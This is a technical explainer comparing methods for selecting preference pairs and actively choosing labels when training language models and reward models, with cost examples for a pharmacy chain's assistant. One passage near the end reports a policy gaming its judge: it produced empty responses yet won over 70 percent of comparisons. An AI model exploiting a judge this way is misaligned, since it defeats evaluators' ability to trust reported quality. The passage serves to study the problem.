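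They first tested this with an artificial measure of quality, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 sections per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three sections and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced it to 1.1, and using pairs with three sections in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. In the first DPO run, the policy had learned that more sections were better, even though no response in its training pairs had more than three.

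A simple classifier shows why this can work. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the ideal weights, so that α = 1 means perfect accuracy. Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.8, which makes it right about 80 percent of the time. Two weaker teachers have α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.3, and are right 67 and 60 percent of the time. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's answers moves its weights along the difference between the teachers' weights, v = θ_c − θ_r, with both scaled to length 1. If θ* is the ideal weight vector, also of length 1, then

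$$v\cdot\theta^*=\alpha_c-\alpha_r=0.2$$

This is positive, so the step has a component in the right direction. The teachers' mistakes also pull the student sideways. Geng and colleagues prove that training can still help if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

where s measures how far the sideways pull reinforces the student's existing errors. With many weights, s is usually close to zero because the errors have little to do with each other. The left side shrinks as the student improves, so a stronger student needs a wider gap between its teachers or a smaller overlap in errors. Training must also stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' mistakes.

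Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its original preference data used responses from much larger models, and having GPT-4o score them cost about $10,000. They replaced this data with responses from two small Qwen models, always labeling the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Training on the new data raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

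One study paired responses from seven sizes of Qwen model, in all 21 possible combinations, to find out how wide the quality gap should be. Benchmark scores rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The policy got worse when trained on either of the two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model's responses with those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. All of these responses were probably much better than the policy's own, and DPO made both the preferred and the rejected ones less likely.

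### Which of nine selection rules worked best?

Melikidze and colleagues built a selection method on the same idea. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, wrote one response each. An ensemble of 20 reward heads estimated a score for each response and a range around it. A selection rule then picked two of the 30 responses, and a large judge model rated both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average rating was labeled as preferred. The method retrained the reward heads after every 64 prompts.

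Suppose the pharmacy chain has four answers to a question about antihistamines and driving, with these estimates:

| Answer | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| C | −0.5 | −2.0 to 1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 |

DeltaUCB looks for the pair that could have the widest gap. If u is the top of a response's range and l is the bottom, it solves

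$$\max_{y_1\neq y_2}\ \sigma\big(u(y_1)-l(y_2)\big)$$

Here it selects B, which has the highest upper bound, and C, which has the lowest lower bound. The gap between them could be as large as 4.8, which would give B a 99 percent chance of winning.

DRTS, short for double reversed Thompson sampling, adds chance:

1. Draw a random score for every answer from within its range, and take the answer with the highest score.
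2. Draw new scores, and take the answer with the lowest.
3. If both draws picked the same answer, repeat the second.

In the example, DRTS always compares A or B with C or D, but the exact pair varies. This lets it select uncertain answers without always favouring them.

Three older rules come from research on dueling bandits, in which an algorithm learns about its options by comparing two at a time. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is C and D, because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 20 to 92 percent. Double Thompson sampling takes the highest-scoring answer from each of the two draws, so it compares A with B. MaxMinLCB also selects A and B, because it takes the answer with the best worst case and compares it with its strongest opponent.

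The other four rules don't use the ensemble. They are random pairing, UltraFeedback's own method, MaxMin (which pairs the best of the 30 responses with the worst) and DeltaQwen, which always marks the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred over the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on each dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the average gap between the two responses' scores on the judge's five-point scale, followed by the gains over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

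| Rule | Gap in judge score | DPO gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

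For DPO, every rule with a gap of at least 1.6 did more than twice as well as every rule with a gap of 1.0 or less. This doesn't fit the plateau at 0.55 that Geng and colleagues found, although the two studies used different judges. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 from random pairing, UltraFeedback's method or the three bandit rules. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback data.

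About half of the DPO gain from DRTS and DeltaUCB came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. Without that benchmark, DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random pairing (0.083 versus 0.036). DRTS also gained two to three times as much as random pairing on three other sets of prompts.

The reward model results are less certain. When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still far ahead of random pairing. But the average RewardBench 2 gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as random pairing's 0.278 from a single run. The main results also used settings tuned on these benchmarks, while random pairing has no selection settings to tune.

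The ensemble's heads sat on top of a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which could already distinguish most good answers from bad ones before the system bought any labels. A pharmacy chain would have no reward model that could do this for questions only a pharmacist can judge. It would also have to generate many answers per prompt, though this costs little compared with $4 for an expert label. Generating 30 answers to each of 60,000 prompts took about 600 GPU-hours, or roughly 5 cents per prompt at $5 per GPU-hour.

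### Which methods save labels, and which save only training?

Some related methods choose prompts instead of pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have the policy write several responses to a prompt and use an existing reward model to predict the outcome of every possible comparison. If p_ij is the predicted chance that response i beats response j, the preference variance is the average of

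$$\big(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

over all pairs. It is 0 when all the responses are equally good, and close to 0.25 when every comparison has an obvious winner. Suppose the assistant writes five answers about a missed antibiotic dose. If four are equally good and one is terrible, the variance is at most 0.10, because only four of the ten pairs have a clear winner. If two are good and three are bad, it can reach 0.15.

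The researchers prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's variance. A prompt with low variance therefore can't change the policy much, but high variance doesn't guarantee a useful change. In tests with two models and two datasets, training on the highest-variance half of the prompts beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-adjusted win rate.

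In the paper's most striking result, the top 10 percent of UltraFeedback prompts gave a win rate of 34.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the full dataset. GPT-4 supplied the labels, although the paper calls them human. The paper also leaves out the obvious control, a random 10 percent of the prompts.

Comparing against a random subset matters because a random subset can itself beat the full dataset. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025), a random 10 percent of the Skywork preference dataset gave a win rate of 19.6 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the full set. Beating the full dataset with a tenth of it is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule works.

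Their own method also keeps the comparisons with the smallest implicit margins, as Yang and colleagues do, but measures the margin as the winner's score minus the loser's. A comparison in which the model scores the loser far above the winner therefore has a large negative margin and is selected first. This means that every comparison must be labeled before any can be selected. Some of the selected comparisons will correct the model's mistakes, but others will have wrong labels.

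Qi and colleagues got a win rate of 20.6 percent by training on a selected 10 percent of the Skywork data, a point better than training on a random 10 percent. Across four datasets, their selection beat a random 10 percent by about 1 point, and it beat the full set on three. Reward models trained on the selected data beat those trained on the full set on only one of the four.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* keeps the comparisons on which different criteria agree most. Each comparison is labelled for one criterion, and small reward models trained on the other criteria predict whether the same response would win on those too. A response that wins on every criterion is probably much better overall, so this rule likely favours pairs that are far apart in quality.

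On the Taobao Live data, the model trained on the selected half scored 1.53 in comparisons with the starting model, against 1.33 for the full dataset and 1.32 for a random half. Training on the half with the most conflict between criteria gave a score of 0.93. But the company had already labelled every comparison, so selection saved only training time.

A simple cutoff can have the same limitation, because a judge has to score the responses first. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap in judge scores from one point to five cut the number of pairs by nearly 99 percent, from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 percent.

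| Method | What it needs before selection | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest implicit margin, ignoring the winner | Responses and a policy trained with DPO | Labels |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB | Responses from varied models and a reward model ensemble | Labels |
| Preference variance | Responses and an existing reward model | Labels |
| Larger model beats smaller model | Two models of different sizes | All labels |
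| Winner's implicit score minus loser's | A label on every comparison | Training |
| Agreement between criteria | A label on every comparison | Training |
| Minimum gap in judge score | A judge's score for every response | Training |

### Why do the results disagree?

One possible explanation is that reward models and policies need different data. A reward model has to make fine distinctions across many kinds of response, whereas a policy mainly needs a direction for its updates. Two results fit this explanation. DeltaQwen was the best rule for DPO and the worst for reward models, while InfoMax gave almost no gain under DPO but a slightly larger gain than random pairing on RewardBench 2. However, Yang et al. and Qi et al. also trained policies with DPO, and both found that small margins worked better.

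Part of the advantage of distant pairs seems specific to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their tests with two DPO variants, IPO and SimPO. With the full 60,000 prompts, the gains from random pairing were close to those from DRTS: 0.123 versus 0.158 under IPO, and 0.166 versus 0.181 under SimPO.

Label noise is another possible explanation. Double Thompson sampling selected pairs that were only 0.3 points apart on average. The judge agreed with UltraFeedback's original preferences 77 percent of the time overall, so it may well have mislabelled many of these close pairs. Yang and colleagues had no label noise, because their experiment defined PairRM's choice as correct.

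But distant pairs can work better even when the labels are reliable. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained models to write code and solve mathematics problems, using automatic checks to confirm that one response was right and the other wrong. They changed only the source of the wrong responses. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, mistakes made by smaller models were better training data than the models' own near misses. For a 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own mistakes with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised its coding score from 59.7 to 63.3 percent.

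Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. A bad mistake returns the smallest number, while a near miss returns the largest unless every number is negative, in which case it returns zero. Training against the near miss also pushes the model away from code that is mostly right. But the losing response can also be too bad. When Cai and colleagues used gibberish of the same length, it added little beyond further training on the right answers.

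The pool of available responses explains more. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to their 15 largest models, its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with a mixture of the five largest and five smallest. A selection rule can't find pairs that are far apart in quality when every response in the pool is good. Yang and colleagues drew all eight responses from one policy, so their largest-margin pairs probably differed much less in quality than the pairs DRTS selected.

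The pool may also explain InfoMax's poor result. With 30 models to choose from, InfoMax kept selecting small, erratic ones because their quality was hardest to predict. Asghari and colleagues had more success with a similar variance rule, but all of their responses came from the current policy.

Studies also define "close" differently. Melikidze and colleagues measured the gap with an outside judge, Guo and colleagues with a reward model, and Yang and colleagues with the policy's own implicit margin. That margin was a poor guide to quality. The policy and PairRM agreed about the winner on only 61 to 63 percent of the pairs with the largest margins and 54 to 55 percent of those with the smallest. Many of Yang and colleagues' "close" pairs may therefore have had a clear winner that the policy's margin did not reflect.

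If so, both sides could be right, and the best comparison for training a policy would have a large difference in quality that the policy doesn't yet reflect. DPO's formula is consistent with this, since it makes its largest corrections where the policy is wrong. The experiments above don't test the two conditions together, but a developer could test them by selecting pairs with a large gap in judge score and a small implicit margin.

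### Which pairs should the pharmacists label?

The pairs that train a policy best may be the ones that least need a human label. When one response is clearly better, a cheap model can usually identify it. Geng and colleagues labeled the larger model's response as the better one in every pair. GPT-4o's labels matched these in 80.5 percent of pairs, and paying for GPT-4o's labels instead did not raise the average benchmark score, which went from 63.4 to 62.9.

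The pharmacy chain could therefore use models of different sizes to generate pairs that are far apart in quality, and let a reward model label the obvious ones. These pairs would teach the assistant general qualities such as clarity and completeness. They wouldn't teach it to catch a wrong dose in a fluent answer, because a general reward model might score that answer as highly as the correct one. It is worth paying $4 each to label comparisons like this, where a pharmacist would see a large difference. The chain can look for them among pairs that involve a dose or a drug interaction and that the reward model scores similarly.

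Geng and colleagues suggest creating pairs with small differences by introducing deliberate errors into good responses or having people make small edits to weak ones. If a pharmacist corrects the dose in one of the assistant's answers, the corrected version is already known to be better than the original. The two differ only in the dose, so length and tone can't accidentally influence the label.

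## Does active selection beat random selection?

Random selection is easy to run, needs no uncertainty estimates, and covers the pool evenly. Active selection has to beat it by enough to justify the extra computation and engineering. Experimental results are mixed on whether it does.

### What did the early tests find?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used active selection to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched two short video clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of these choices. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked contractors to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

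To test this rule, the researchers repeated the training with random pairs, using labels calculated from each task's true score. Active selection made the results worse on some tasks. They called their rule a crude approximation and suggested estimating the value of each answer instead.

Collecting labels throughout training mattered more. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so their rallies went on indefinitely.

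Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the same idea on language, with real human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model had 417 million parameters. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the label of one, up to a total of 4,096. They tried three selection rules:

- the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50–50
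- the comparison on which an ensemble's predictions varied most
- the comparison to which a randomly chosen member of the ensemble gave the highest reward

None was significantly more accurate than random selection over five runs.

A second experiment suggests why. Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the whole dataset, so they knew the true probability of every label. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its errors was at most 0.36, too weak for disagreement to be a good guide to its mistakes. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so labels it gave an 80 percent chance were correct about 80 percent of the time. But its members disagreed too little about the comparisons they got wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect this was because all the members started from the same pretrained model.

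### How did Google DeepMind cut the number of labels tenfold?

Asghari and colleagues gave each ensemble member a fixed random network, as described earlier, to make the members differ more. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and science. To simulate annotators, they scored both responses with a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices, then drew a winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probability.

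They compared four ways of collecting labels and training:

1. **Offline:** collect all the labels on the original policy's responses, train a reward model, then train the policy.
2. **Periodic:** after every 400 batches of 64 labels, train a new reward model and policy on all the labels so far, then collect more labels on the new policy's responses.
3. **Online with random pairs:** update the reward model and the policy after every batch. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, and the annotator compares two of them chosen at random.
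4. **Online with active selection:** do the same, but have the annotator compare the two responses whose predicted preference varies most across 100 ensemble members.

For one prompt, the policy had to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The active rule chose "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison. The pair it ranked lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. Random selection would sometimes use a label on a pair like that.

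With fewer than 20,000 labels, the fourth method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. But these two methods differ in much more than the choice of comparisons. The online methods use fresh responses, update continuously and train the policy on different pairs. They also change the training signal for each response to

$$p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

where p is the reward model's predicted chance that the response beats the other one in its pair. Without the small positive number ε, a response with p below one half becomes less likely and one with p above one half becomes more likely. Online training of this kind improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. Adding ε, which favours both responses slightly, prevented the collapse.

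The effect of selection is the difference between the third and fourth methods, which share all these changes. The paper plots win rates for both methods and, of online learning and selection, attributes a large gain to each, but it doesn't report how many labels selection saved. A developer who already updates the policy online therefore can't use the tenfold figure to estimate how much a selection rule would add.

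Selection added very little computation in this experiment. Both online methods already generated 16 responses per prompt for policy training, so selection added only the small ensemble.

The policy also learned mostly from pairs that no annotator had seen. In each round, it trained on the 64 labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same 64 prompts. It then wrote 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and trained on two pairs from each prompt, matching the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. Annotators had labelled only 64 of these 256 pairs, and even for those, the training signal came from the reward model's prediction.

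This arrangement avoids having to choose between close and distant pairs. The reward model gets labels on comparisons where its predictions are uncertain, and the policy trains largely on responses that the reward model scores far apart.

### Is a thousandfold saving plausible?

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million actively chosen labels would match a billion offline ones. They fitted the following curve to the win rates of each method:

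$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100 percent faster. Setting the two curves equal shows how the projected saving grows:

$$\text{saving}\ \propto\ n^{\,b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1}$$

For the saving to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 2.0, the saving at a million labels would be 500-fold, and at 1.8 it would be about 230-fold. Small errors in the fit therefore change the projection a lot.

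The extrapolation also goes far beyond the experiment, which had one label for each of 200,000 training prompts. A billion offline labels is 5,000 times that number. The formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, but a model with 9 billion parameters may stop improving well before that. And a developer who could afford a billion labels wouldn't collect them all on the original policy's responses. The thousandfold saving, unlike the measured tenfold one, depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

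### When did random selection do just as well?

Oh and colleagues tested Active Preference Learning, which picks prompts with high entropy and then the pairs with the largest implied margins. They used four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They first taught each policy to imitate good responses, then trained it with online DPO on pairs of its own responses, chosen either actively or at random, with the same number of labels. The model that labelled the pairs also judged how often each trained policy beat its starting point.

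The full results cover 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, each averaged over three runs. The table shows how many times each method had the higher win rate.

| Judge | Combinations | Active ahead | Random ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 6 |
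| **Total** | **27** | **10** | **17** |

Many of the differences were within the variation between runs, but random selection was ahead in all six tests with the GPT-5 judges. On harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85.1 percent with random pairs and 66.4 percent with active selection. With the 7-billion-parameter policy and the full GPT-5 model as judge, random selection reached 54.7 percent, while active selection reached 49.0 percent, slightly below the starting model.

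Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses already provide plenty of useful comparisons, so a selection rule can add little. Their results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that selecting by largest margin works poorly for these models. *ActiveDPO* had already found that this rule did worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B.

Active selection did sometimes prevent a policy from collapsing. On harmlessness with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection and stayed level with active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random selection and by 0.4 with active selection. The random runs varied so widely that one or two bad runs out of three probably explain most of these drops.

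The protection wasn't reliable, though. The average benchmark score fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with either method. A developer could guard against collapse more cheaply by testing the policy on standard benchmarks during training and stopping when the scores fall.

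On one H200 GPU, each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. Most of the extra time went to generating and scoring responses that were never used in training.

### What happens when only the selection rule changes?

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, ran one of the clearest tests of selection. Their method decides which prompts need a label from an expensive source and which can use a reward model's prediction. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses, and each of 20 reward heads votes for the one it scores highest. If V_j heads vote for response j, the disagreement is

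$$-\sum_j \frac{V_j}{20}\,\ln\frac{V_j}{20}$$

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant writes 20 answers about antihistamines and driving. If all the heads vote for the same answer, the disagreement is 0. If 19 vote for one answer and one for another, it is 0.20, and if they split 10–10, it is 0.69. In each batch, the method finds the cutoff that best separates prompts with high disagreement from those with low disagreement. It pays for labels only on the high-disagreement prompts, and it skips prompts where no suitable pair has a clear predicted winner.

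The method uses predictions for more than half of the prompts, which would save labels even if the prompts were chosen at random. To test whether the choice of prompts also helped, Singhal and colleagues ran a version that sent the same share of prompts to the expensive source but picked them at random, keeping everything else the same. Choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget they compared, and it did better overall in all three pairs of runs. This is good evidence that the choice of prompts helped, although the policy had only 1 billion parameters.

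The exact cutoff mattered less. Always labelling the 46 percent of prompts with the most disagreement led to nearly the same final win rate. In single runs, even labelling 15 percent seemed to work about as well.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* provides formal significance tests, but in a very different domain. It covers 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and navigating a maze. The reward models were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units. Each received eight initial labels and then 60 more, calculated from the true score with some deliberate errors. Every experiment was repeated 12 times with active and with random selection, for five methods of estimating uncertainty.

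The table shows how much active selection increased the area under the curve of prediction quality plotted against the number of labels, a measure of learning speed. Each p-value is the probability of an advantage at least that large if active selection had no effect.

| Uncertainty method | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
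| Sampling many versions of the last layer | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF (the paper's own method) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Three of the five methods benefited significantly from active selection when the acquisition rule was expected information gain. With rules based on disagreement or on the entropy of the prediction, active selection did worse than random selection for at least one of the methods.

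The ensemble gained the most from active selection, but PreferenceEKF still scored 0.05 higher when both used it. PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from selection, so it would have beaten the active ensemble by about 0.04 even with randomly chosen labels. Using a better method to learn from the labels helped more here than choosing them better. The same might be true of a language reward model, but an experiment with 60 labels and a tiny network is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters trained on thousands of labels.

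### Why do the studies disagree?

The experiments differ in what they select, what they train and where the labels come from.

| Study | What the rule looks for | Model | Labels | Active compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Uncertain comparisons in a fixed pool | 417 million parameters | People | No significant gain |
| Asghari and colleagues | The most disputed pair among 16 new responses | 9 billion | Gemini-based reward model | Better, but no figure for labels saved |
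| Oh and colleagues | High-entropy prompts, then large margins | 1.7 to 7 billion | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No consistent gain |
| Singhal and colleagues | Prompts on which reward heads disagree | 1 billion | Reward model | Better in all three paired runs |
| *Subspace Inference* | The highest expected information gain | Tiny networks | True scores with added errors | Better for three of five methods |

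The two studies differ most clearly in their acquisition rules. Oh and colleagues pick pairs that the policy already scores far apart, while Asghari and colleagues look for pairs on which plausible reward models give different preferences. If the first rule fails, that is weak evidence against the second. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of active selection.

The policies also learn from the labels in different ways. Under online DPO, the policy trains directly on the pair that the annotator compared, so each pair must both be informative and push the policy in a useful direction. With a separate reward model, the policy can train on other pairs, so the labeled pair only needs to be informative.

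The pool of candidates also affects how well active selection works. Gleave and Irving could choose only among existing pairs, and they point out that writing new ones might have made selection more useful. But a wider choice can also make the results worse. When Melikidze and colleagues used an uncertainty rule called InfoMax to choose among 30 very different models, it kept picking the erratic ones.

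Model size is a less convincing explanation. If selection stopped helping as models grew, the 9-billion-parameter policy should have benefited least, but its reported gain was large. All of these models are small by current standards, so selection may or may not help at the largest scale.

The headline figures differ so much because the papers use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues compare their full method with offline training, while Oh and colleagues give both methods they compare fresh responses and online updates. A developer who still trains offline would probably gain most from collecting labels on the current policy's responses, even if annotators compared random pairs.

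### When does selection pay for itself?

Selection saves money if

$$f\,N\,c > C$$

where N is the number of labels needed with random selection, f is the fraction that active selection saves, c is the price of a label and C is the extra cost of selecting.

In 2017, using fewer labels would have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices between video clips took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. Training the agent cost about $25 in computing. They concluded that reducing labelling further was already bringing diminishing returns.

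Expert labels change this calculation. Suppose the pharmacy chain would need 5,000 labels with random selection, and computing costs $5 per GPU-hour. With batches of 64 and the extra 172 seconds per cycle that Oh and colleagues measured, selection would add about four GPU-hours, or $19. The chain's model may be much larger and it may need several attempts, so allow $200. Building and checking the selection system might take an engineer another 40 hours at $100 an hour. (All of these prices are assumptions.)

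| Price per label | Labels to save to cover $200 of computing | Labels to save to cover $4,200 in total |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2,000 (40 percent) | 42,000 (impossible) |
| $1.30 | 154 (3 percent) | 3,231 (65 percent) |
| $4.00 | 50 (1 percent) | 1,050 (21 percent) |

When people do the labelling, computation adds little to the cost. Even a method that takes 20 times as long per cycle adds less than half a cent of GPU time per label in this example. The engineer's time costs much more. Melo and colleagues' BAL-PM saved 33 percent of labels on Reddit summaries. At $4 a label, the same saving would be worth $6,600 to the pharmacy chain, enough to cover the full $4,200 cost. At $1.30 a label, it would be worth $2,145, and the chain would lose money.

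Larger projects can spread the engineering cost over more labels. With 50,000 labels at $1.30 each and ten times as much computing, selection would break even if it saved about 9 percent of the labels.

In Singhal and colleagues' experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary online DPO used 64,000 labels and about 22 GPU-hours per run. Their method used about 27,000 labels and 53 GPU-hours, and it reached a higher win rate. At $5 per GPU-hour, the extra computing cost about $155 and replaced some 37,000 labels, or about 0.4 cents for each label saved. That is worthwhile for any human label, and even for the synthetic labels that Banerjee and colleagues bought at about a cent each. Some of the saving came from using predicted labels rather than from choosing prompts well.

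A bad selection rule also costs more when labels are expensive. If the pharmacy chain needed 10 percent more labels with a selection rule than with random selection, it would spend an extra $2,000 at $4 a label, plus the cost of building the system. The results with GPT-5 judges suggest this is a real risk.

### What can't simulated labels show?

Nearly all of the positive results for language models come from simulated annotators, including Dwaracherla and colleagues' earlier tenfold saving and the same group's newer one. Simulation lets researchers test many methods with hundreds of thousands of labels, but simulated annotators are unusually easy to learn from.

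Singhal and colleagues' reward model always gives the same answer to the same comparison, as PairRM did in the test of close pairs. Asghari and colleagues' annotator chooses randomly, but with exactly the probabilities the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A pharmacist who is tired or prefers longer answers makes other kinds of mistakes. These mistakes could be more common among the comparisons a selection rule picks, since unusual or closely matched answers are harder to judge.

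Real annotators also disagree with one another. *Subspace Inference* tested five methods on labels from crowdworkers, and none predicted the labels well. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers' differing preferences, which its method treats as one person's.

Christiano and colleagues compared real and simulated labels. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On many Atari games, about 40 percent fewer simulated labels were enough to match the results from human labels. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap, including mistakes, differences between contractors and labels that arrived in bursts. Human labels worked better than simulated ones on one robot task, because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Simulated labels alone would not have shown this benefit of good instructions.

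Another problem is that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes when the same model provides the labels and judges the result. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's responses initially averaged 206 characters. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the Beaver judge gave the policy a win rate above 70 percent.

Results can be less favorable when outside judges do the scoring. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Singhal and colleagues' largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, scored 17.2 percent after an adjustment for style. It scored 17.0 percent before preference training, and ordinary online DPO reached 17.7 percent. These differences are well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval 2, the same policy improved from 29.7 to 44.4 percent, but a similar method that used more labels also reached 44.4 percent.

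Simulated annotators also answer immediately. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 labels, so collecting 20,000 labels took about 313 rounds. If the pharmacy chain's pharmacists returned one batch a day, those rounds would take more than ten months. Larger batches would shorten this, but the model would choose more of its comparisons using outdated estimates.

Two studies have tested active selection on Reddit summaries with real human labels, though neither trained a policy. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from selecting by uncertainty. Melo and colleagues also found none until they added a term that spread the labels across different prompts.

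The pharmacy chain can run a similar test without buying extra labels. If its first comparisons are chosen at random, it can hide their labels, reveal them in batches picked by a selection rule, and check whether accuracy on a separate test set rises faster than with random batches. It should repeat the test several times, because a single result could be luck. With only a few hundred comparisons, the test would probably understate how much selection could help with a larger pool. If the rule does clearly worse than random in this test, the chain can avoid paying to build it.

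## How should one budget be divided among several applications?

Applications that share a labelling budget may differ in how much harm a bad answer does, what a label costs and how quickly more labels improve the results. Suppose the pharmacy chain has $10,000 to spend on training labels for two assistants. One answers customers' questions about drugs, and the other helps warehouse staff find and pack orders. A pharmacist's label costs $10, and a general annotator's label costs $1.

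### Where should the next dollar go?

Error usually falls quickly with the first labels and more slowly after that. A common way to describe this is a power law:

$$\text{error}=a\,n^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. Shen and colleagues found that the gain from doubling the data differs between preference datasets, so each application needs its own curve.

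Let w be the weight of an application, meaning how much one error there matters, and c the price of a label. The chain wants to make the sum of w × error across its applications as small as possible. One more dollar buys 1/c labels, which reduces an application's weighted error by about

$$\frac{w\,a\,b}{c\,n^{1+b}}$$

If this number is larger for the drug assistant than for the warehouse assistant, moving a dollar to the drug assistant lowers the total. At the best split, the last dollar therefore brings the same weighted improvement everywhere. When b is the same for every application, this gives

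$$n\ \propto\ \left(\frac{w\,a}{c}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

Suppose that b = 0.5 and a = 1 for both assistants, and that an error about drugs matters four times as much as an error about the warehouse. The drug assistant then gets (4/10)^(2/3), or about 0.54, labels for every label the warehouse assistant gets. At $10 per drug label and $1 per warehouse label, the spending ratio is 5.43 to 1. The drug assistant gets about $8,445, which buys 844 labels, and the warehouse assistant gets about $1,555, which buys 1,555.

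The drug assistant gets most of the money but fewer labels. Splitting the money equally would raise the total weighted error by 18 percent, and the chain would need to spend about $14,000 more to make up for it.

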